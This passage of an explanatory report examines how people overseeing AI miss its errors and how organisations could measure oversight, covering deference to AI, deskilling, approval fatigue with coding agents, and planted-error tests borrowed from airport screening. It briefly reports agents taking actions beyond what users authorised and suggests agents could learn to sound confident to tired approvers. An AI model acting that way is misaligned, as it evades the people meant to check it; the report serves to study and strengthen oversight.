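Average accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. The AI was wrong about every recording in the last block and there were only two possible answers, so 58% is also the hit rate, the share of the AI's errors that participants caught. Participants who judged the recordings before seeing the AI's answer caught 52%, compared with 65% for those who saw its answer first. The groups were small and individuals varied widely, so chance may account for some of that gap, but judging first did not improve accuracy overall.

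The errors came when participants revised their initial answers. In the last block, anyone who switched to the AI's classification replaced a correct answer. The initial answers were about as accurate in that block as in the first, so the participants had not become too tired to classify heart sounds.

These participants seem to have treated the AI as the better judge. This is not anchoring in the strict sense, because they already had an answer of their own. As the AI's reliability fell, they became less confident in their first answers, even though those answers were no worse. Their trust in the AI fell only from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale between the first and last blocks, more slowly than their confidence in their first answers. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the claim of 96% accuracy led participants to doubt themselves when the AI disagreed with them.

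A real system would rarely go from 90% accuracy to zero within 40 cases. The blocks also came in the same order for everyone, and the researchers can't separate the effect of the AI's errors in the last block from the effect of the mismatched displays. Doctors at work would have more information about each patient, but they might also be tired or in a hurry.

### Losing track of what the system is doing

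Only 6 of the 48 participants in the heart-sound trial mentioned afterwards, without prompting, that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 said they had noticed. Most participants therefore rejected some of its wrong answers without realising that the system as a whole was failing. A doctor who did the same in a hospital might correct several patients' results but never report the malfunction affecting everyone else's.

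Aviation researchers call a similar difficulty the out-of-the-loop problem. Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2017), in *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, describe it as a loss of awareness that can affect how well operators perceive, understand and anticipate events. They cite the crash of an Eastern Airlines L-1011 whose crew were concentrating on a red cockpit light and did not notice that the autopilot had disengaged and the plane was slowly descending.

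Poor displays can have the same effect. Before another crash, at Mont Sainte-Odile in France, the pilots selected the wrong units for the descent, which made it far too steep. The selection button showed the units, but the main display did not, so even an alert pilot could easily have misread it.

Automation can also leave people with so little to do that they stop following events. Gouraud and colleagues describe a simulator experiment in which a high level of automation left pilots with no need to interact with the system, and they thought more about unrelated matters instead of planning the rest of the flight. Gouraud and colleagues suspect that this mind wandering is closely linked to complacency, but they don't know whether people stop paying attention because they trust the system or come to trust it because they have stopped paying attention.

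An overseer who reviews individual cases may pay full attention to each one and still know little about how well the system is working overall. For example, a software update might make an AI less accurate for older patients, and a doctor who sees only a few of them each week would be unlikely to notice. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers could better detect such changes with tools that track results across many patients. Similarly, someone who approves an AI agent's actions one at a time could lose track of the agent's goal.

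### Lacking the knowledge to see the error

Some overseers check carefully but don't know enough to recognise a mistake. The recruiters could open every section of an application and still have to guess a candidate's mathematical ability from details such as education. Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists performed better when given contextual information, but not when given AI predictions. Giving overseers access to a patient's history may therefore help them more than encouraging them to concentrate.

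Professional training may not include the knowledge that an overseer needs. DHInsights, a digital health publication, reports experiments in which an AI classified patients by how sensitive they were to a treatment. In one experiment, patients were just as likely to recover without the treatment as with it, but the doctors did not notice. Noticing required comparing recovery rates, which is as much a statistical skill as a medical one. The doctors were also no better at spotting the AI's classification errors than the non-professionals in an earlier experiment.

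But experts who accept wrong advice don't always lack knowledge. *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (2020) cites a study in which experienced physicians failed to overrule between 33% and 48% of incorrect advice about mammograms. In another, doctors who received occasional wrong advice about electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) became much less accurate than they had been without help. The second result is hard to explain by lack of knowledge, since the same doctors did better on their own.

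### Losing practice

An overseer may start with the necessary skill but lose it by letting the AI do the work. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. AI can mark possible polyps, growths that sometimes turn into cancer, but the doctor still has to find any it misses.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied how well doctors who regularly used AI did without it. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises the results from four Polish centres, where 19 experienced doctors performed 1,443 colonoscopies without AI. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a type of polyp that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of these examinations in the three months before the centres introduced AI and 22.4% in the three months afterwards. The confidence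 interval for this drop of 6 percentage points is 1.6 to 10.5.

The study was observational and compared two periods, so the AI may have caused only part of the decline, or none of it. The patients may have differed in ways the researchers could not fully adjust for, and detection might have been falling anyway. Marcin Romańczyk, who led the research, was surprised by the result and speculated that over-reliance on AI was partly responsible (Fortune, 2025). Even if he is right, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They might have got used to waiting for the software to mark polyps and searched less actively when it was off. That habit could disappear faster than a lost skill would return.

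A later Norwegian trial found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it and then without it again. The six experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more in 28.3% of colonoscopies before they used AI, 26.7% while they used it and 27.2% afterwards. For the seven less experienced doctors, the share rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% afterwards. The less experienced group's results before and after using AI did not differ significantly once the researchers allowed for differences between individual doctors.

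The Norwegian results make a large loss of skill less likely but don't rule out a moderate one. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a fall from 28% to about 23%. Three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the final period, too few to show much about them individually. The experienced doctors also found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose practice. An editorial about a separate study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, likewise calls that study's findings reassuring.

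None of these percentages measures how often doctors catch the AI's errors. A doctor who finds fewer polyps without AI will probably also find fewer of the polyps the software misses, but testing that directly would require examinations in which the software was on and had missed a known polyp.

### What workload and vigilance scores could reveal

Researchers have to measure overseers' state and their success at catching errors in the same experiment to find out which of these problems the scores can detect. Singh, Tiwari and Singh did this with 120 people who looked for automation malfunctions in a flight simulator and rated their workload on the NASA-TLX. In the experiments with AI, Schlicker and colleagues measured confidence and trust, Dell'Acqua recorded time and clicks, and Goulas and colleagues asked for opinions of the grader. These data don't show whether the people who missed the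 most errors also felt the busiest or most tired, so the table is partly a prediction from how each cause works.

| Cause of missed errors | Workload score | Vigilance score | More direct test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complacency | May reveal competing tasks, but not how the overseer divides attention between them | Likely to miss it if the overseer is alert but attending to something else | Compare detection with and without the overseer's other duties |
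| Anchoring or deference to the AI | Unlikely to reveal it | Unlikely to reveal it | Compare answers to the same cases with and without the AI's output |
| Loss of awareness | A very low score may point to too little involvement | May reveal a wandering mind, but not a misleading display | Ask what the system is doing and whether it has changed |
| Lack of knowledge | Ambiguous, since the work may feel hard or deceptively easy | Cannot reveal it | Test the overseer without AI, with plenty of time |
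| Loss of practice | May rise when the AI is off | Cannot reveal it | Repeat the test without AI every few months |

Workload scores are most useful when the AI adds work. In *Managing risk and resilience in autonomous and intelligent systems*, a study of AI safety in healthcare, participants worried that clinicians would have to cross-check every area of a chest X-ray that the software highlighted. A questionnaire or a time-budget ratio could show that the checking took too long. But in the 1993 flight experiment, the group with constant automation and the group with varying automation had the same duties, so their workload ratings might have been similar even though one group missed far more failures.

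Eye tracking could be a better measure of complacency if it recorded where people looked instead of how sleepy they seemed. Gouraud and colleagues cite several experiments in which operators looked at the raw information less often when they could rely on automation. But an overseer can look at the right part of an X-ray and still defer to the AI's reading.

To find out why rested, unhurried overseers miss errors, a tester could have them judge similar cases without seeing the AI's answers. If they get most of them right, they know enough to do the job, and the organisation should look at how it presents the AI's answers and what it tells them about the system's accuracy. If they still get the same kinds of cases wrong, they need better information, more training or more practice, or the organisation needs different overseers.

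## Can work logs show that oversight has become a formality?

Tests like these take overseers away from their work, but the software they use every day may already record much of what they do. A typical log shows when the overseer opened a case, when they made the decision, whether they followed the AI, and which supporting documents they looked at. ProPublica's figure of 1.2 seconds per claim at Cigna came from internal records. Other organisations could search their own logs for signs that review has become a formality, but most of those signs can also have innocent explanations.

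### One override rate, two very different reviewers

The claims reviewer in the earlier example checked 1,000 recommendations, of which 20 were wrong, and objected to 61. Suppose a colleague gets a similar batch and also objects to 61.

| | Reviewer | Colleague |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs rejected (of 20) | 12 | 6 |
| Correct outputs rejected (of 980) | 49 | 55 |
| Override rate | 6.1% | 6.1% |
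| Hit rate | 60% | 30% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.9 | 1.1 |

The reviewer and the colleague have the same override rate, but the colleague catches half as many errors. If someone else settles each objection, upholding every justified one and a tenth of the others, the reviewer's batch ends up with about 13 errors and the colleague's with 19 or 20. The colleague's result is hardly better than having no review.

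The override rate is a poor guide here because it consists mostly of false alarms. In the earlier notation, where e is the share of outputs that are wrong, H the hit rate and F the false alarm rate,

override rate = eH + (1 − e)F

When 2% of outputs are wrong, overrides of wrong outputs can add at most 2 percentage points to the override rate. If the reviewer stopped catching errors altogether, the override rate would fall only from 6.1% to 4.9%.

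A falling objection rate is just as ambiguous. If a new version of the AI makes 5 errors per 1,000 outputs instead of 20, a reviewer who is as good as before will object to about 53 of those outputs. If the AI stays the same but the reviewer catches only 4 errors instead of 12, the reviewer will also object to about 53. In both cases, the manager sees the rate drop from 6.1% to 5.3%.

Inattention can raise the override rate as well as lower it. Clinicians with alert fatigue override more warnings, whereas the easy option for someone reviewing AI recommendations is usually to approve them.

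### Looking for patterns instead of averages

Changes in how a person works may be more informative than an average. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that prolonged use of AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction, erodes the abilities people need to oversee them. The table lists the signals from their inventory of remedies that an organisation could monitor without anyone rechecking the overseer's decisions.

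| Signal | Worrying pattern | Another possible explanation | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review time | Falls while the approval rate stays the same, or doesn't rise when the AI's work is more complex | Practice, or a run of familiar cases | Earlier research on AI-assisted decisions |
| Override rate | Falls over time or as the work gets more complex | A better AI system | Earlier research on medical alerts |
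| Requests for evidence | Don't increase when more is at stake | The screen already shows what the overseer needs | New proposal |
| The agent's style | Becomes more confident or easier to skim as overseers show signs of fatigue | A software update, or different tasks | New proposal |

Developers may train agents on users' approvals. If tired users approve whatever sounds fluent and confident, this training could make agents sound more fluent and confident without improving their work.

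Mitchell and colleagues say the signals based on evidence requests and style are their own new ideas. Their position paper reports no tests of any of the four signals on people overseeing agents. They also warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that the measures can lose their value once they become targets.

As a session went on, the mammogram readers in England sped up and recalled fewer women, but their cancer detection did not fall significantly. Those two changes are the signals with earlier research behind them, and both would have raised a false alarm here. The busy airport screeners showed the same two changes, but they did miss more threats. Times and decisions alone could not have shown which group was getting worse.

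Comparing easy cases with difficult ones requires a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on the reviewer, such as the length of the file or the number of changes an agent has made. But short, ordinary-looking cases can also contain errors, and a reviewer who rushed them would still look careful in this comparison if they slowed down for long files.

### Busy reviewers who still miss the error

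Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, compared signals like these with people's success in catching errors. They first interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI. One pointed out that even a long exchange could be mindless if the person contributed little more than "yes", "no" or a request to fix something. It took a visible problem for several of them to notice that they weren't checking properly.

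The researchers then asked 36 people with at least basic Python skills to complete six short programming tasks with an AI agent that wrote the code. The code for two of the tasks had a defect that the automatic checks did not reveal. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions. They fixed the defect in 28 of the 71 attempts with usable results, or 39%. They still rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the attempts where they did not fix it.

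Time on the task was one of the better signals. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time may have gone into repairing the defect, so a long review could result from finding an error as well as from being careful. Participants who succeeded also spent more of their time not typing (62%, compared with 43%), so software that treated an idle keyboard as inattention would have wrongly penalised them.

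Counting checks was much less useful. Participants did at least one check beyond the compulsory one in 65 of the 71 tasks, but they did checks that could expose the defect in only 35. For example, one piece of billing code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. A log that only counts test runs would record both checks the same way. In five tasks, participants had evidence of the defect but didn't realise what it meant.

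Participants did three tasks, saw their results, and then did three more. The share of defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%, but the share of tasks on which they made an extra check stayed at about 92%. They had chosen better checks and understood the checks' results better. This suggests that an organisation would need to record what reviewers looked for, as well as how often they looked. It is not a direct test of the evidence-seeking signal that Mitchell and colleagues propose, because Dissanayake and colleagues did not vary the stakes.

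The tasks were small, and success rates ranged from 8% for the hardest defect to 75% for the easiest. A time limit based on one kind of error might therefore work badly for another.

### Approving an agent's actions

A coding agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code can ask a software developer for permission before each command or file change, which may mean hundreds of requests a day. Approval fatigue is the tendency to stop paying close attention to such requests.

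Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of requests. By August 2026 they accepted 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), so rejections had fallen from 7% to 3%. Users may have become less careful, but the agent may also have made fewer bad requests, or Anthropic may have counted requests differently.

Anthropic suspects that many users approve commands by reflex, partly because users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents but a smaller share of its commands. This is weak evidence, because a plan contains more to disagree with. A developer might reject a plan because they prefer a different design, whereas most commands are harmless steps towards a goal they have already accepted.

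A very high approval rate can also go with good review, because a careful person would approve nearly everything if dangerous actions were rare. Anthropic reports that the automated checker it built to replace human approval blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 actions by its employees' agents. The checker still stopped 83% of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user authorised.

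An experiment gives better evidence of carelessness than work logs do. Anthropic had 1,053 paid professional testers use Claude Code and replaced one permission request per session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Approval rates could not have shown this, because if one command in 1,000 is dangerous, someone who refuses every dangerous command has an approval rate only 0.1 percentage points lower than someone who refuses none.

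The testers had less to lose than most users because they were not working on their own projects. Each saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. The decline may reflect fatigue, but testers who had seen 50 harmless requests also had good reason to expect another. Anthropic doesn't report how often they refused harmless commands, so it is unclear whether they became worse at recognising danger or just more willing to approve. The company used the results to justify making the automated checker the default on several of its plans.

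Many developers admit that they don't read permission requests carefully. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked 107 software practitioners how they handled these requests. About 48% said they read them carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

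Developers who review code carefully may still approve other actions without looking closely. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, the figure was 61%. Records of careful code review therefore don't show that the same staff also check commands, some of which can delete data or expose passwords without leaving any trace in the code. Only 20% of the developers said they logged or audited what their agents did.

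Some of this behaviour has little to do with fatigue. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026), a post from OpenAI, also mentions lack of expertise as a reason users approve commands they don't fully understand. The request may also leave out information the user needs to judge it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of the command "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains. A developer could study that line for a minute, which would count as a long review time, and still not know what they were approving.

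Reducing the number of requests may not be enough to make people more careful. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond its instructions. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 60% of the unauthorised ones, although they spent an average of only 8 seconds on each action. The descriptions were in plain language, which may be why such quick decisions were often right.

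Another group set rules in advance and then received only 11 requests on average. When an unauthorised action reached them for approval, they approved it 67% of the time, compared with 40% in the group that reviewed every request individually. The comparison is imperfect because people's own rules determined which requests they saw and Yan did not assign everyone at random. Eighteen requests are also probably too few to tire anyone. But the result is a reason to check whether people make better decisions when they receive fewer requests.

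### Experienced users who stop approving

Some users stop approving individual actions but continue to supervise. According to Anthropic data summarised in Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, according to The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a repost of Anthropic's article.

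Anthropic infers that experienced users have switched from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary. An employer that logged only approvals could wrongly conclude that its most experienced developers had stopped overseeing their agents.

These users may interrupt more often without preventing more harm. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers said they stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, but only 34% said they did so because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. Such a command may also finish before anyone can interrupt it. And people who stay for 750 sessions may have differed from other users from the start.

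### What logs can establish, and what someone has to recheck

Very short review times can prove that a reviewer didn't read the whole file. At 300 words a minute, a 3,000-word file takes ten minutes to read, so a reviewer who decides after 20 seconds hasn't read it. They may not have needed to, if the decisive fact was on the first page. An organisation should therefore work out the least material that a proper decision requires and count the decisions made in less time than it takes to read that material. Logs can also show that a reviewer never opened a necessary document, approved fifty cases with one click or switched off permission requests. A long review time is much weaker evidence that the reviewer read the material, because it may include time spent on other things.

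Logs can also show that reviewers have an impossible workload, without anyone having to judge individual decisions. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, recommends setting a maximum sustainable load for each reviewer and tracking approvals per hour, time per decision and the age of the queue. If the load exceeds the limit, the organisation should slow the system down, pause less important agents or add reviewers.

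Someone has to recheck the decisions to find out whether they were right, and starting with the overrides takes the least work. In the claims example, an expert would have to examine only 61 cases per reviewer to find that 12 of the first reviewer's overrides and 6 of the colleague's were justified. If the software had assigned the cases at random, this would suggest that the first reviewer catches about twice as many errors, even though nobody knows that each batch contained 20. With numbers this small, the difference could be chance, so the organisation would need several such batches.

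Each reviewer approved 939 outputs. The first reviewer's approvals include 8 missed errors, and the colleague's include 14. An auditor who rechecked a random 100 approvals from each would have about a 40% chance of finding no errors in the first reviewer's sample and about a 20% chance of finding none in the colleague's, even though the colleague is the weaker reviewer.

Auditors can find more errors by concentrating on suspicious cases. Anthropic used an AI model to grade sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated checker. People who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work, which would explain some of the gap. The percentages can't be turned into a hit rate, because nobody counted the dangerous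 actions that users had refused or the harm in sessions that were never flagged.

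## Can planted errors test overseers at work?

A tester can plant known errors in an overseer's normal work and record which ones the overseer catches, instead of searching old decisions for missed errors. The psychologist Donald Broadbent, quoted in Schwaninger and Wales's *One year later*, described this method in 1964 as a common suggestion for radar operators and industrial inspectors. Airports have used it for over 20 years to test the people who X-ray luggage.

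### Fictional weapons in real luggage

Airport X-ray machines occasionally test screeners by showing a gun, knife or bomb that isn't in the bag. The January 2020 version of the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015) allows two ways of doing this. The software can project a stored X-ray of a weapon, called a fictional threat image, onto the X-ray of a passenger's bag. It can also show a complete prerecorded bag with a weapon inside, but only where the screener can't see the actual luggage. The weapons must appear in varying positions, and nothing may warn the screener that a test is coming.

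*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) describes how this worked at one European airport. The software had about 1,000 images for each type of X-ray machine, with each weapon shown from four angles. It chose images at random and aimed to insert one into 2.9% of bags. Screeners pressed a button when they suspected a prohibited item, and a message immediately showed whether the item was a test. If it was, they examined the bag again without the fictional weapon. If it wasn't, staff searched the bag or tested it for explosives. The EU rules also require a message when a screener misses a fictional weapon.

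Screeners are usually scored on the share of fictional weapons they detect. At many airports, those who score below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before they return to the X-ray machine. Some airports also reward or penalise screeners for their scores. The tests are also meant to give screeners practice at finding weapons and feedback on how well they do it, which they would otherwise almost never get because real weapons are so rare.

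### How far to trust the scores

A score used to judge people should be reliable, meaning that it would be similar with a different set of test images. Reliability runs from 0, when the differences between people's scores are pure chance, to 1, when they are entirely real. *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) compared screeners' hit rates on odd and even days. For 333 cabin baggage screeners, the correlation was only 0.33 after seven months. For 74 hold baggage screeners, it was 0.70 after one month and 0.94 after sixteen. The cabin images may have been too easy, since almost everyone scored highly. The hold baggage system used harder images and always showed a given weapon in the same position in the same bag, which reduced the effect of chance on scores.

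Buser and colleagues analysed 1.2 million tests of 728 cabin screeners over four years. They found that a standard formula accurately predicted how reliability rises with the number of tests. If the reliability is r, then multiplying the number of tests by k gives a reliability of

kr / [1 + (k − 1)r]

About 100 tests per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for comparing groups. Doubling that to 200 should raise it to about 0.82. Decisions about individuals call for a reliability of at least 0.8, which took an average of 214 tests, and ideally more than 0.9, which took 481. The average screener saw 345 tests in six months, spread over roughly 12,000 bags. By the last six months, hit rates had risen and most scores were bunched near the top, so a reliability of 0.9 would have required 728 tests, more than any screener had seen. The screeners may have become more skilled or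 grown familiar with the images.

Even a reliable score could measure the wrong thing, such as a knack for spotting fake images. The US aviation authority was concerned about this by 2000, when Monichetti and Snyder's *Test and Evaluation Plan for the Laboratory Validation* proposed comparing screeners' performance on fictional and real threats. Buser and colleagues checked the scores against 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. When a screener's hit rate on fictional weapons was one standard deviation higher, the odds of catching the real item were almost 50% higher. But screeners caught 79% of the real items, a smaller share than of the fictional ones. The score therefore helps distinguish better screeners from worse ones, but overstates how many real weapons they would catch.

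Unrealistic images may be one reason. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had 51 screeners rate 600 test images. The screeners judged that about a third had visible flaws or showed something implausible, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% when the software projected the weapon among loose items in a tray and 8% when it projected the weapon into a bag.

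Screeners can also raise their hit rate by rejecting everything slightly suspicious. In Hofer and Schwaninger's cabin data, individual screeners rejected between 0% and 19% of ordinary bags. These figures aren't exact false alarm rates, because some of the rejected bags may have held real weapons. The hold baggage system avoided this problem by also showing prerecorded bags known to be harmless.

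### A version for AI oversight

In February 2026, the European Civil Aviation Conference was planning a paper on using threat image projection with software that automatically detects prohibited items (ECAC, 2026). But the method doesn't depend on X-rays. An insurer, for example, could use it to test the people who review its AI's recommendations on claims.

The insurer first needs a collection of realistic errors. It could start with errors that reviewers and appeals have already exposed, but a test using only these would be too easy, because it would leave out the errors that everyone missed. Experts should also recheck a random sample of approved claims and add any errors they find. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) included missed cases in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*. They added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of 14 radiologists, and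 some of the cancers came from mammograms that a radiologist had originally passed as normal. An outside organisation could also prepare the errors, so that the insurer can't make its own test easy. In the UK, the technology company QinetiQ manages the items used for the fictional threat images and reviews image quality for the authorities, according to its *Aviation Security Performance Improvement Using Threat Image Projection (TIP)*.

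The insurer should then grade the errors by difficulty, for example by trying them on experienced reviewers who won't take the test. Suppose two reviewers each catch 80% of easy errors and 40% of hard ones. If one gets 15 easy errors and 5 hard ones, and the other gets 5 easy and 15 hard, the first should catch 14 of 20 on average and the second only 10. Giving everyone the same mix removes this source of unfairness. The insurer should also discard errors that nobody could recognise from the file.

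The planted cases have to look like the others. The software should insert them at random times and in the usual format, and any explanation given with a wrong recommendation should support that recommendation. Evans and colleagues gave their planted mammograms invented names and identification numbers. The insurer also needs to plant correct recommendations, prepared in the same way as the wrong ones. Otherwise reviewers could learn that any odd-looking file contains an error.

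The software has to intercept the decision on a planted case before it reaches a claimant or the payment system. If the case was a real claim with an altered recommendation, the software restores the original recommendation and the reviewer decides again, just as a screener re-examines the bag. An invented claim is safer because nobody is waiting for the outcome, but inventing a convincing medical file takes work. An AI agent's commands can take effect within seconds, so the software must block a planted command whatever the overseer decides.

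The last step is to score the reviewer. A reviewer who catches 24 of 40 planted errors and rejects 5 of 100 planted correct recommendations has a hit rate of 60% and a false alarm rate of 5%, which is enough to calculate d′. An objection to an ordinary output should count as a false alarm only if an expert has checked the output and found it correct, since the reviewer may have found a real error.

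### Experts who doubted the AI

In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) planted errors in the output of an AI system that scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on qualities such as factual accuracy and pacing. Twelve experts with teaching experience first scored 12 videos themselves. They then saw the AI's scores and reasons, and rated how far they agreed with each one. The researchers had changed 34 of the 120 scores by at least two points. They warned the experts that the AI could be wrong, but didn't mention the changes. They later excluded 8 of the changed scores, either because the experts didn't clearly agree or because recognising the error required knowledge from outside the video.

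The experts caught the remaining 26 errors 44% of the time, meaning they gave them an agreement rating of 1 or 2 out of 5. They rated 10% of the AI's correct scores that low too. Those rates imply a d′ of about 1.1. The experts caught 55% of the errors that were off by four points, but only 29% of those off by two.

This test was easy in some ways, because the experts had already judged each video without the AI and more than a quarter of the scores they checked had been changed. An overseer who rarely sees errors might catch a smaller share of them. But teaching quality is partly a matter of opinion, and the experts agreed only moderately with one another before they saw the AI's scores. Some of the misses may have been honest disagreements with the reference answer.

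The experts often doubted the AI's score without changing their own. They revised their own score in 21% of cases when the AI's score was a planted error and in 17% when it was correct. Keeping their score may have been how they acted on their doubts, because someone who distrusts the AI has no reason to abandon an independent judgement. But many overseers don't record an answer of their own, and the AI's recommendation takes effect unless they object. A claims reviewer who doubts a wrong recommendation but clicks "approve" still lets it through. A test at work should therefore record the final decision as well as any doubts.

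### How many errors a test needs

The fewer errors a test contains, the more the hit rate depends on luck. If H is the hit rate and n the number of errors, the 95% margin of error is approximately

1.96 × √[H(1 − H)/n]

With 20 errors and a hit rate of 0.60, the margin is about 21 percentage points, so the true hit rate could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 81%. Reducing the margin to 5 points takes about 369 errors. The table shows how many outputs an overseer would have to review to encounter that many.

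| Errors in the test | Margin at a hit rate of 60% | Outputs needed if 2% are wrong | Outputs needed if 20% are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 21 points | 1,000 | 100 |
| 50 | 14 points | 2,500 | 250 |
| 100 | 10 points | 5,000 | 500 |
| 369 | 5 points | 18,450 | 1,845 |

At 100 reviews a day, 18,450 outputs would take one person about 185 working days. By then, the AI might have changed and the reviewer might have improved. The false alarm rate is much easier to measure. If it is about 5%, 73 correct outputs are enough for a margin of error of 5 percentage points.

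A team of ten could judge 369 errors in a tenth of the time, but the result would describe the team rather than any one member. Each member would also have to judge different errors. The 12 experts in the EduPanel experiment made 312 judgements about planted errors, for which the formula gives a margin of 5.5 points. But they all judged the same 26 errors, so the true margin is probably wider, because one unusually hard error could lower all 12 scores.

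### Why not plant more?

If the insurer planted enough errors to make 20% of outputs wrong, a reviewer would see 369 of them in less than four weeks. But people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, so this test would probably overestimate the reviewer's usual hit rate.

Evans and colleagues' experiment suggests how large the difference could be. They spread their 100 mammograms over nine months, which raised the share of women with cancer from about 0.3% to only 1%. The radiologists missed 30% of the planted cancers. Nine months later, six of them read the same 100 cases in a single session, in which half of the women had cancer, and missed only 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that the practice had missed during normal work. A hospital relying on the second test would have expected its radiologists to catch 88% of cancers, when they had caught only 70% of the planted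 ones during normal work.

The rarity of cancer may not explain the whole difference, because the radiologists took the second test in a laboratory and knew it was an experiment. Evans and colleagues doubt that motivation explains the difference, since the radiologists had more reason to be careful when they thought they were examining real patients.

Planting errors slowly keeps the test realistic but gives little data on each person. Each radiologist saw only about seven or eight planted cases during normal work, so Evans and colleagues had to treat the whole practice as a single reader. An organisation could instead plant errors permanently at a moderate rate, as airports do. The higher error rate then becomes part of the job, and may itself help people catch more errors. The measured hit rate is accurate for that job, but it could fall if the organisation stopped planting errors.

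### Tests that overseers recognise

Once overseers can recognise the tests, their scores are a poor measure of how they handle real errors. The EU rules are meant to prevent this by requiring image libraries large enough that a screener is unlikely to see the same prerecorded bag twice within 12 months. For airports that use fictional weapons as on-the-job training, the original 2015 text on EUR-Lex required a library of at least 6,000 images showing 1,500 different items. An insurer would also have to keep adding planted errors and retire those that almost everyone catches.

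None of the radiologists reported recognising a planted mammogram. But people may not volunteer that they can spot the tests. After a test period, the insurer could show reviewers a mixture of planted and genuine errors and ask them to pick out the planted ones. If they did much better than guessing, the insurer should distrust their scores from the test period.

A new version of the AI may make kinds of mistake that are missing from the insurer's collection, and reviewers who have practised on the old ones may overlook them. The problem is worse for AI agents, because developers can't list all of an agent's possible actions and failures in advance, as Mitchell and colleagues point out. A good score on planted errors is therefore evidence only about the kinds of error the tester thought to include.

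The feedback can also mislead people. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners may wrongly assume a bag is safe once the software tells them it contained no fictional weapon. A claims reviewer who objects and then learns the case wasn't a test might likewise withdraw a justified objection. The software should send that message only after someone has dealt with the objection.

### Escapes and consent

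If the software fails to intercept a planted error, the insurer could refuse a patient's treatment because of its own test. Evans and colleagues blocked their planted cases from any official interpretation. An insurer could have its payment system reject every planted case independently of the review software, so that a single fault could not release one. It should also keep planted cases out of its accuracy statistics and any data used to train the AI. If a mistake could be fatal and the software can't reliably stop it, it is better to run the test in a simulation.

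Some people will also object to being tricked at work. Evans and colleagues obtained the radiologists' written consent and an ethics board's approval. The airport screeners knew that the software was testing them, but not when. In *Human review*, the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, lists "mystery shopping exercises" with deliberately misleading information as an option for checking human review. An employer could follow the airports' example by telling overseers that it plants errors and how it will use the results, without revealing which cases are tests. Knowing about the tests might make overseers more careful than usual, but secret tests could destroy their trust in the employer once they found out.

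How an employer can fairly use the results depends on how many errors it planted. At the airport, a score based on 20 tests would have had a reliability of only about 0.3. An insurer that plants 20 errors for each of its 30 reviewers can learn a lot about the team as a whole, but it shouldn't discipline a reviewer for having the lowest score.

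## Can workload and vigilance scores stand in for error detection?

Planting errors can take months to produce a trustworthy score for one person. A workload questionnaire takes a few minutes, and the red-circle test of alertness takes ten. If good results on these showed that an overseer was catching errors, an organisation could avoid most of that work. Whether they show this is a question of validity, and psychologists distinguish several kinds.

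### Valid for what?

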